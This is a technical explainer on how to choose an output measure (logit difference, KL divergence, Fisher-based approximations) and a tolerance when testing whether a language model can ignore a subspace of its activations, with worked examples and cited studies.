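# Choosing the output measure and tolerance for activation subspaces that a language model can nearly ignore

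## What it means for a language model to ignore part of its activations

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation, which its layers revise one after another. Many changes to an activation hardly alter the final probabilities. A set of directions in activation space forms an ignorable subspace if replacing the activation's components along those directions changes a chosen measure of the output by no more than a chosen tolerance, on chosen inputs. The model does not determine the measure, tolerance or inputs, so two careful researchers who choose them differently can test the same directions and reach opposite conclusions.

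Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, run most tests of this kind. Engineers who want smaller models run them too.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer maintains a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while its feed-forward block (MLP) works on one position at a time. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made it standard to view the stream as a channel that the layers share. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers at each position.

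After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector and a matrix called the unembedding maps it to one score for each token in the vocabulary, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. This distribution depends only on the differences between logits, because log(pₐ / p_b) = zₐ − z_b, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged.

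A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some chosen directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. Subspaces are a natural unit of study because models appear to use them as units too. *Talking Heads* traced features that two models write into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream for later layers to read. The orthogonal projection onto a subspace is P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For an activation h, Ph is the part that lies in the subspace and the point of the subspace nearest to h. The remainder, h − Ph, is perpendicular to the subspace.

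### The replacement value

Ablation replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − P(h − r)

The edited activation is h′ = (h − Ph) + Pr, where P projects onto the subspace. It keeps the part of h outside the subspace and replaces the part inside with the corresponding part of another vector r. The remaining layers then run on h′ as usual.

No replacement value r is neutral, because a transformer has no built-in value that represents missing information. Zero replacement sets r = 0, which can mislead because activations often vary around a large constant, and zeroing removes that constant along with anything specific to the input. Mean replacement sets r to the average activation over a reference set of texts, which can mislead when no real text produces that average, for instance when it lies halfway between two clusters. Resampled replacement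 takes r from another, randomly drawn text, which can mislead because it replaces the original information with that text's information.

Replacing a component's value can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, while spoofing is the harm from what the replacement inserts. They give the example of a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies on a single component. Without that component's information, a sensible output would be 50–50, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the component's value is replaced with its value on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with certainty and the loss is infinite.

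Their remedy, which they call optimal ablation, is to find the constant r that does the least harm on average over the inputs. No other input-independent replacement can do better, so any extra damage under zero, mean or resampled replacement comes from spoofing. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, spoofing accounted for most of the damage those three methods did to the median attention head or MLP block. Optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling.

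Optimal ablation is therefore the most lenient constant replacement for testing whether a model can ignore a subspace. A subspace that fails under it carries something the model needs on those inputs. A pass is weaker evidence, because the search fits r to the same inputs and output measure that the test uses, and because, as Li and Janson concede, the constant may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. Similarly, a dormant pathway can make an idle subspace look important.

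How much the choice of r affects a result depends on how much the test replaces. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, mean and resampled values on the same circuits, which are sets of components identified as responsible for a prediction. When the test replaced the circuit, the three results were within seven points of each other. When it kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. The higher figure for zero is misleading, because zeroing also removed the components that had been pushing against the prediction. Ignorability tests often resemble the second test, since the interesting claim is usually that most of the space does not matter.

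### Exact and approximate cases

Sometimes we can tell without any data that a model ignores a direction. If no later weight reads the direction, the model ignores it on every input, whatever the replacement or measure. The clearest example comes from LayerNorm, the normalisation step through which each layer of GPT-2 reads the stream. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that LayerNorm first removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and that no later parameter can restore it. Adding 5 to all 768 numbers in the stream therefore has no effect. This exact case covers only one direction, and only in models with LayerNorm. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not remove this component.

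Directions that a model nearly ignores are easier to find than those it ignores exactly, but they are also easier to misjudge. The singular values of the unembedding measure how strongly it amplifies each direction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that in GPT-2 these values drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits directly. Yet certain neurons write almost entirely into those directions. They affect the logits indirectly by making the activation vector longer, which shrinks every other component when the final normalisation divides by the vector's overall size.

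The unembedding is also only the last part of the model to use the activations. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) swapped activation components between texts along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, across four consecutive layers at a time. For most sets of four layers, the models' loss on ordinary text stayed close to normal. But when Qwen3-8B had to repeat a string of random tokens, swaps starting at any layer from 4 to 20 cut its copying accuracy nearly to zero, so later layers were evidently using components that the unembedding does not. The drop was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

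A model can also ignore a direction to first order, meaning that a small change along it leaves the logits almost unchanged. These directions form the null space of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such null spaces are large in language models. However, the first-order result holds only for small changes around one input, while an ablation can be a large change and must leave the output nearly unchanged on many inputs, so a direction in the null space is a candidate that still has to be tested by ablation.

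### Six choices in one formula

Outside the exact case, the verdict takes this form. Let f(h) stand for the output that the rest of the model computes from h. The subspace is ignorable if

Agg over x in D of M( f(h), f(h − P(h − r)) ) ≤ τ

where h is the activation on input x. Each symbol stands for a decision.

| Symbol | Decision | For example |
|---|---|---|
| P | the subspace, with its layer and token positions | ten directions at the last token, layer 18 |
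| r | the replacement value | the mean over a separate set of texts |
| D | the inputs | passages of web text |
| M | the output measure | the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered distribution lies from the original |
| Agg | the way of combining inputs | the average, or the worst case |
| τ | the tolerance | a number in the units of M |

Some measures also need to know the right answer or the token that came next, which M can take as an extra argument.

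Changing only the prompt distribution D can reverse the result. Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the same 5% of directions between token positions in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B for two sets of questions, and measured how often the model still preferred the right answer. On yes/no questions about cities, which the model answers from memory, the rate fell from 1.00 to 0.99. On questions whose right answer is in a supplied passage that contradicts what the model has memorised, it fell from 0.88 to 0.22. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) states the general rule that such experiments give no evidence about behaviour outside the chosen distribution of prompts.

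M can do the same. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) used mean replacement on the final activation of ten models, again in the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. On average, these changes moved the logits less than random changes of equal length did, but moved the predicted probabilities several times as much. The directions carry much of the difference between the few leading candidate tokens, and that difference has little effect on a distance that counts all tokens equally.

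Many low-rank subspaces have little effect when ablated, so the choice of P needs a baseline. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies models trained on two languages and compares each rank-8 subspace with a random one of the same rank and with one from a separately trained model.

### Low variance, no information, no effect

The formula tests for causal effect. Two easier tests that people often use instead are not valid substitutes: measuring how much the activations vary along a direction, and checking whether a classifier can read anything from it. An activation with just two numbers can show this.

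Suppose the first number is +10 when a text comes from a book and −10 when it comes from a web forum. The second number is +0.1 when the sentence's subject is plural and −0.1 when it is singular. All four combinations are equally common. Later layers ignore the first number and set the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" to 50 times the second number.

The first direction has a variance of 100 and perfectly identifies the source of the text, but ablating it has no effect. The second has a variance of 0.01 and carries no information about the source, but replacing it with its mean, which is zero, changes the logit difference from +5 or −5 to 0. The probability of the correct verb (out of these two) then falls from 99.3% to 50%. Keeping only the first direction would therefore retain 99.99% of the variance but remove the model's preference for the correct verb.

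If the inputs include only plural subjects, the second number is always 0.1 and carries no information. Replacing it with its mean then changes nothing, but replacing it with zero still takes the logit difference from 5 to 0. The statement "this direction has no effect" is therefore incomplete without specifying the replacement r and the input distribution D.

Real models show the same gaps. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions, which hold about 95% of the variance, in blocks 3 to 8 raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions and 99.9% of the variance still tripled it, to 145. The percentage of variance kept is a poor guide to the effect on the model's output here because a few very large directions dominate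 the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a single direction with 93–94% of the variance at two layers of Pythia-1.4B.

Ablating a subspace associated with a property may not remove the property from the activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the directions along which activations shift when the same problem appears in eleven languages, and projected them out (the formula above with r = 0). It then tested whether probes, simple classifiers that read a property off activations, could still identify the language. At the layers the paper singled out, the accuracy of a probe trained on intact activations fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. A probe retrained on the edited activations stayed above 99.7% throughout, because other directions still encoded the language. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends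 this retraining before interpreting an ablation result, which requires training one extra classifier.

The other mistake is to assume that a model uses whatever information a probe can read from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found no correlation in the model BERT between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt word prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the features that make up a truthfulness probe into those that the model's answers were also sensitive to and those that only the probe relied on. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some activations changed the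 answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the distinction using causal inference. In their terms, a probe establishes an association, while an ablation establishes the effect of an intervention, and evidence of an association does not justify claims about the effects of interventions.

### What the verdict is for

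How strict the test should be depends on how the result will be used. The least demanding use is to reduce how much of the activation needs explaining. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the fifteen features that appear to carry the names in a name-completion task account for 30.7% of the activation's variance. Variance is a poor guide to importance, but ablating the rest of the activation can show whether it matters. If the claim concerns only this task, it is enough to use prompts from the task and a measure tied to its answer, and a small residual effect does little harm to the explanation.

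A compressed model loses the discarded directions on every text it processes, usually in many layers at once, so a test for compression has to use inputs that resemble real use and remove all the directions together. For example, *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of directions each layer keeps according to how sensitive the output is to them, and evaluates the result by the rise in perplexity. An average measure like perplexity is reasonable for compression if the user can accept occasional bad predictions.

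The hardest claim to support is that an explanation leaves nothing out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model, and a simplification is faithful only if the parts it omits don't affect the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a demanding version of this standard to components of a model's weights. On any given input, it should be possible to remove any combination of the supposedly unimportant components without changing the output. Removing them all at once is too weak a test, because two components can push the output in opposite directions and cancel, so that the output changes only when one is removed without the other. The same can happen with two directions in an activation. A low average change in output across inputs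 would not be enough either, since an explanation presented as complete is wrong if it fails on a single input.

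## Using the logit difference on one task

An output measure has to reduce tens of thousands of logits to one number. When a claim concerns a single behaviour, researchers usually keep only two of the logits and subtract the logit of a chosen wrong answer from that of the right one. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through the standard example, the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The next word should be "Mary", so the logit difference is

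LD = z_Mary − z_John

In GPT-2 small it is about 3, which makes "Mary" roughly 20 times as likely as "John" (e³ ≈ 20).

### The share of the gap that survives

Whether a fall of half a logit is large depends on what the model would do without the relevant information. A second prompt supplies that reference point. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the logit difference, still computed as Mary minus John, becomes negative. Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. An ablation on the clean prompt can take its replacement value from the corrupted one, and the normalised score is then the share of the gap between the two prompts that survives:

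S = (LD_ablated − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 1 means that the ablation did not change the logit difference, and a score of 0 means that it changed it as much as changing the name in the prompt does.

Suppose the clean and corrupted values are 3 and −3, and an ablation lowers the logit difference to 2.4. The score is 5.4/6, or 0.9. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) instead uses the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains, which here is 2.4/3, or 80%. The two scores differ more when an ablation does serious damage. As Nanda points out, setting every logit to zero brings the logit difference to 0, which is halfway from −3 to 3. A model with no preference between the names therefore scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0% on the second. In this symmetric case, a tolerance on the first scale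 has to be half as large to be equally strict.

Scores can also exceed 1, when the ablation strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, therefore uses two summaries, one that rewards high scores and one that adds up the distances from 1 in either direction. An ignorability test needs the second approach, with a limit on |1 − S|, because the model was using the subspace even if removing it makes the model more confident.

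Dividing by the gap exaggerates small changes when the gap is small. If the clean and corrupted values are 6 logits apart, an ablation that lowers the logit difference by 0.1 gives a score of 0.98. If they are 0.05 apart, the same change gives a score of −1. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced extreme scores on individual prompts to this division. They had GPT-2 small choose between singular and plural verbs, and compared circuits of various sizes with the full model. On one prompt the score was 0.267 away from 1 for a circuit of 31 connections, but around 80 away for a larger one. The worst scores came from prompts where the full model's gap was close to zero, even though the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than elsewhere. They used a difference of probabilities for this task, but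 the arithmetic is the same with logits.

Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the total change over all prompts by the total gap. For example, if two prompts have gaps of 6 and 0.1, and an ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on each, the first loses 5% of its gap and the second 300%. The average loss is about 150%, whereas the pooled loss is 10%. Pooling this way gives prompts with small gaps very little weight and can hide variation between prompts, so it helps to report the raw logit differences as well. The gap is occasionally negative because the model prefers the wrong answer. Such a prompt does not show the behaviour in question, so there is little point in asking whether an ablation preserves it.

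### Why researchers prefer it to probability and accuracy

If we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, the logit difference is a linear function of the last activation, which is the sum of everything written to the residual stream. The measure therefore suits transformers, because we can compute each component's direct contribution separately and add the contributions up. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", whatever the other components do. By contrast, they estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

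The sign of the change in logit difference also shows whether a direction was helping or hurting the right answer. If ablating the direction lowers the logit difference, it was helping, and if ablation raises the difference, it was hurting.

The subtraction also removes effects that the two answers share, such as a change that raises "Mary" and "John" equally relative to all other words. Nanda lists several computations that have such shared effects, including recognising English text, expecting a name, and favouring names that have already appeared. Someone studying how the model chooses between the names would rather leave these out.

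Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. In the reverse of an ablation, they ran the corrupted prompt, restored the clean activation of one component or a few adjacent layers, and measured how much of the clean behaviour returned. They corrupted prompts either by swapping words, as above, or by adding random noise to the embeddings of those words.

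On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", probability and logit difference gave different results about where the model looks up the fact. With swapped words, restoring MLP blocks at the last token of the landmark's name had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect in probability but the middle tokens had the larger effect in logit difference.

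Probability had a more basic problem on the task with the two names. GPT-2 small has two attention heads, called negative name movers, that lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table shows how many of the two heads each measure detected, averaging over 500 prompts.

| How they corrupted the prompt | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
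|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the second "John" for "Mary" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Added noise to the second "John" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swapped the first "John" and "Mary" for unrelated names | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Added noise to the first "John" and "Mary" | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The probability measure failed to detect one head in the first row because probability cannot fall below zero. The corrupted prompt gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027, and restoring the undetected head lowered the probability by 0.022. Ablation on the clean prompt has the same problem near a probability of 1. If removing a harmful direction raises the logit difference from 5 to 7, the probability of the right name (out of the two) only rises from 99.3% to 99.9%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, that direction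 would count as ignorable.

Heimersheim and Nanda turned this experience into general advice, which is to be wary of measures that are discrete, too sharp, or sensitive to things one did not mean to test:

- **Discrete measures**, such as accuracy or the rank of the right answer, change only when a threshold is crossed. Most behaviours depend on many contributions, so an important one can appear to do nothing, and a minor one can appear decisive because it happened to tip the balance. Accuracy is more suitable for confirming a finished explanation, when the question is simply whether the model still gets the answer right.
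- **Sharp measures**, above all probability, exaggerate effects near the point where the answer flips and flatten them elsewhere. The log of the probability is better, but it also stops rising once the right answer dominates.
- **Unspecific measures**, such as the probability or log probability of "Mary" alone, cannot separate a change that favours "Mary" over "John" from one that favours names in general.

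They recommend computing several measures, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They also warn that the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters, but later work has largely followed their recommendation. *MIB* cites it as the reason for using the logit difference, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that used the same scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the clean-to-corrupted gap the canonical statistic for tasks like the one with two names, and *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses the normalised score as given above. As exceptions, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language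 Model Generalization* (2025) uses the KL divergence, and Wu and colleagues use the logit difference only for tasks with single-token answers. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, worried that the logit difference might miss some effects of steering a model towards or away from refusals. They checked it against a measure built from KL divergences and kept it after finding only marginal differences.

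### Directions that the logit difference misses

That agreement cannot be relied on when the question is what a model ignores. At the last layer, the logit difference has the form

LD = d·h / s + c

Here h is the final activation and s is the scale by which the normalisation step divides it. The vector d is the unembedding's vector for "Mary" minus its vector for "John", adjusted for the normalisation's fixed weights, and c is a constant. If s stays fixed, the logit difference depends on h only through d·h, so ablating any direction orthogonal to d leaves it unchanged, whatever the replacement value. In GPT-2 small, someone could ablate 767 of the 768 dimensions and get a perfect score of 1, though the logits of the other 50,255 tokens might have changed greatly.

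In a normal run, s changes. If the removed directions held three quarters of the activation's squared length, zeroing them halves s and doubles d·h / s. Nanda found that this effect made linear approximations inaccurate even near the last layer, where he had expected them to work almost perfectly, and suggested holding s at its value from the unablated run. Holding s fixed helps identify which directions the unembedding reads. But s has to be free to change when testing how the ablation affects the running model, because GPT-2's confidence-regulating neurons affect the output mainly through s.

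The limitation is less severe at earlier layers, where the logit difference responds to more of the activation space. A full ablation can be a large change, and later layers can turn a difference along one direction into a difference along another. For one prompt, the logit difference still has a single gradient, so a sufficiently small change orthogonal to it has almost no effect. The logit difference also reflects information only to the extent that it affects the choice between the two names.

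Adding more answers helps only a little. With K answer tokens, the difference between any two of their logits is a combination of the K − 1 differences from the first token's logit, so at most K − 1 dimensions at the last layer can affect these differences (again with s fixed). A set of prompts that uses 100 different names tests at most 99 dimensions, and a multiple-choice question with four options tests at most three.

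Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, studied the multiple-choice case in four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Each prompt contained sensor readings, a user's claim that contradicted them, and four possible answers. The models usually sided with the user when the readings were raw numbers, although the sensors were always right. To find out why, the researchers divided changes in the final activation into two parts. One lay in the "answer subspace", which the unembedding vectors of the four answer tokens span, and the other was orthogonal to it. They excluded the direction of the activation itself, since moving along it changes only the vector's length, which normalisation removes. This left between 2,047 and 4,095 dimensions depending on the model, of which the answer subspace occupies at most four. (They count the four logits themselves.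 The choice between answers depends only on differences, for which three dimensions are enough.)

They proved that the orthogonal part has no first-order effect on the answer logits. A first-order result describes only small changes, and the changes in their experiments were roughly a third to two thirds of the activation's length. At the last layer, however, we can calculate the full effect. Adding an orthogonal part makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the four logits by a common factor, ignoring any bias terms. An orthogonal part half as long as the original activation would shrink the differences between the answer logits by about 11% and leave their order unchanged.

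The ablations fit this account. On questions about a person's physical activity, removing the part of the user's influence that lay in the answer subspace raised accuracy from at most 1.6% to between 4.7% and 30%. Removing a component outside the subspace left accuracy unchanged in all twelve combinations of model and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tested. Random directions did no better, because a random direction in a space of 4,095 dimensions has only about 3% of its length in a given four-dimensional subspace. Zhang and colleagues also pushed activations in 802 cases where the model had answered wrongly. Pushing along random directions corrected none of them, while pushing along the direction that separates the right answer from the user's corrected 80.2%. At the last layer, almost any small subspace therefore passes a test based on answer logits, so we learn very little about a particular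 subspace when it passes.

### Which claims it can support

The logit difference is the right measure for a claim about one named behaviour, such as "ablating this subspace does not affect GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name in sentences of this kind". The claim is about two logits, so a measure that included the rest of the vocabulary would also count irrelevant changes. However, the choice of wrong answer matters, because an ablation that leaves the correct name, "Mary", well ahead of "John" might put "Alice" ahead of both.

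One remedy is to compare the right answer with a group of alternatives, which makes the result less dependent on any single alternative. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit over all four options, and Nanda suggests comparing a name with a thousand common names. But averaging a thousand logits still gives one number, so at the last layer the measure still depends on one direction. Recording the thousand differences separately would test many more directions.

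The logit difference is the wrong measure for the claim that a model ignores a subspace, because that claim concerns every token the model might produce. A large change in the logit difference refutes the claim, since it means the relative probabilities of the two answer tokens have changed, but an unchanged logit difference does not establish it, because a third token can take most of the probability from both answers without changing their ratio.

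## Using the KL divergence over the whole next-token distribution

To test the claim that a model ignores a subspace, researchers have to compare two whole distributions: p from the normal run and p′ from the run with the ablation. They usually do so with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖p′) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / p′ₜ)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the result is in nats. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose we draw the next token from the model's original predictions and score the original and ablated runs by minus the log of the probability each gave that token. KL(p‖p′) is how much higher (worse) the ablated run scores on average.

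The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(p‖p′) weights each token by its original probability, so it is large when the ablation takes probability away from tokens that were likely. KL(p′‖p) weights each token by its new probability, so it is large when the ablation gives probability to tokens that were very unlikely. Suppose an ablation raises one token from a probability of one in a million to 5% and shrinks all the others in proportion. KL(p‖p′) is then 0.05 nats, and KL(p′‖p) is 0.49 nats. If the ablation instead lowers a token from 5% to one in a million, the two values swap.

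Studies of activations mostly use KL(p‖p′), which is suited to checking whether the model's predictions are preserved. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use KL(p′‖p), summed over the positions of a generated text. They shift a model's activations to increase a reward, and want to stop it from writing things that the original model would hardly ever write. An ablation can also make a model write such things, so computing both directions is worthwhile if rare outputs matter, such as instructions that the model normally refuses to give.

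### From logit changes to nats

Let Δₜ be the amount by which the ablation changes the logit of token t, and let E_p stand for an average over tokens weighted by their original probabilities. The softmax then gives p′ₜ = pₜ exp(Δₜ) / E_p[e^Δ]. Putting this into the definition gives an exact formula:

KL(p‖p′) = log E_p[e^Δ] − E_p[Δ]

When the changes are small, log E_p[e^Δ] is approximately E_p[Δ] + ½ Var_p(Δ), where Var_p is the variance with the same weights. The averages cancel, which leaves

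KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ Var_p(Δ)

Entesari and colleagues derive the same approximation for KL(p′‖p), so the two directions agree when changes are small. If every logit moves by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a shift does not affect the probabilities. Halving a small change cuts the divergence to a quarter.

If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.3 and "Alice" 0.1, and an ablation only adds 3 to the logit of "Alice", the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" does not change.

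| Token | Original probability | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.6 | 0 | 0.206 |
| John | 0.3 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Alice | 0.1 | +3 | 0.691 |

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays at log 2, or 0.69, even though the top token changes from "Mary" to "Alice". The KL divergence is log E_p[e^Δ] − E_p[Δ]. Here E_p[e^Δ] is 0.9 + 0.1 × e³, or 2.909, and E_p[Δ] is 0.3, so the divergence is log 2.909 − 0.3 = 0.768 nats.

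The small-change form gives only ½ × 3² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.405 nats, so with a tolerance of 0.5 nats the ablation would pass under the approximation but fail under the exact formula. The approximation can also overestimate the divergence. If the ablation subtracts 3 from the logit of "Alice", the exact value falls to 0.200, but the small-change form still gives 0.405 because a variance does not depend on the sign of the change. The approximation is good for changes a tenth as large. Adding 0.3 to the logit gives 0.0041 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.0044.

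### The pullback Fisher operator

To apply the small-change form at an earlier layer, we need to know how a change in the activation there affects the logits. For a small change δ, the answer is Δ ≈ Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. We can also write the variance as a matrix product, Var_p(Δ) = ΔᵀFΔ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. Combining the two gives

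KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ δᵀKδ, with K = JᵀFJ

The matrix K is called the pullback Fisher operator because it carries F back from the logits to the layer where the change takes place. For a unit vector v, vᵀKv measures how sensitive the prediction is to small steps along v. If vᵀKv is 0.0001 and an ablation removes a component of length 10 along v, the predicted divergence is ½ × 0.0001 × 10², or 0.005 nats. Ablating a whole subspace changes the activation by δ = −P(h − r).

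*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that K is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at δ = 0, even though K contains only first derivatives of the network. The terms with the network's second derivatives vanish because they are multiplied by the slope of the divergence with respect to the output, which is zero when the two distributions are equal.

Mudarisov and colleagues multiply K by a vector v without writing K out in full. They compute u = Jv by automatic differentiation, then w = Fu, and finally Jᵀw. The middle step needs no large matrix, since each entry of Fu is pₜ times the difference between uₜ and the average of u under p. Finding all the important directions takes many such products. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derived the same operator to steer models with fewer side effects. They calculate that building J for a model with 8 billion parameters would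 take thousands of products at every steering step, and instead use an approximation that needs a few hundred partial runs of the model.

For a given subspace and input, running the ablation takes little compute and gives the exact divergence. K is more useful for finding subspaces to test, because its many eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero are directions along which small changes barely affect the prediction on that input. Mudarisov and colleagues compared changes of equal length in ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. At almost every layer, changes along the top eigenvectors of K moved the prediction orders of magnitude more than changes orthogonal to them. The effective number of sensitive directions increased with depth but remained far below the dimension of the residual stream. The small effects of the other directions can still add up, so discarding all of them at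 once needs a separate test.

### How well the operator predicts the divergence

Mudarisov and colleagues checked the approximation by adding random changes of several sizes to the residual stream and comparing the effects with the predictions from K. They measured the KL divergence from the model's original prediction and the change in cross-entropy loss on the actual next token. K predicted the KL divergence well for changes of moderate size. For the smallest changes, the divergence was too small to separate from numerical noise.

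K alone predicted the change in loss poorly. The gradient of the loss predicted it much better, and adding the term from K made almost no difference. To see why, suppose the ablation adds 0.1 to the logit of "Alice" in the example with three names. If the next word is "Mary" or "John", the loss rises by 0.0105 nats. If it is "Alice", the loss falls by 0.0895. Both changes are roughly proportional to the change in the logit, but when we average them with the weights 0.9 and 0.1, they almost cancel and leave 0.0005 nats, which is the KL divergence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p minus a vector with a 1 at the actual next token, which is zero only if the model was certain of that token. The gradient of the KL divergence is p minus p, which is always zero, so the quadratic term is the largest one left.

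The approximation also holds in smaller models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes at three depths in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The model families included Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers.

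Ablations, though, are often larger than these small added changes. The closest evidence comes from 303 ablations that Picozzi ran in Pythia-410M. Each set to zero one feature found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions). The divergences predicted from K had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact ones, compared with 0.896 for a ranking by how strongly each feature was active. The predictions therefore ranked the ablations in nearly the right order, but a tolerance applies to the size of the divergence, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether the predicted sizes were right. Picozzi also used K to predict how much disturbance a steering method could avoid by taking K into account. As the steering steps grew, the measured reduction in disturbance fell from 92% to 76% of the predicted reduction, which suggests that predictions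 from K become less reliable for large changes.

Studies disagree about where in the network K is most uneven. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the gap between sensitive and insensitive directions usually widens towards the last layers, whereas Picozzi found the strongest unevenness in early and middle layers, as did Wang and colleagues. The studies used different models and ways of measuring unevenness, so computing K at the layer of interest is safer than relying on either trend.

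### Converting nats into probabilities and logits

Pinsker's inequality makes a KL divergence easier to interpret by converting it into a limit on changes in probability. For any set of possible next tokens, the two runs' probabilities differ by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore guarantees that no set's probability on that input changes by more than about 0.07. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. In the example with three names, the divergence of 0.768 nats gives a limit of 0.62, and the probability of "Alice" rose by 0.59.

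The same limit implies that the top token's probability can fall by at most √(KL/2) and a rival's can rise by at most that much. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the top token therefore cannot change if its original lead was more than about 0.14. If its lead was smaller, the top token might change even though the model's probabilities have moved little.

Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between two probabilities, but not their ratio. If an ablation makes a token a hundred times as likely, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, KL(p‖p′) is about 0.0001 nats, which is below almost any tolerance. Even so, a chatbot with millions of users might produce that token many times a day.

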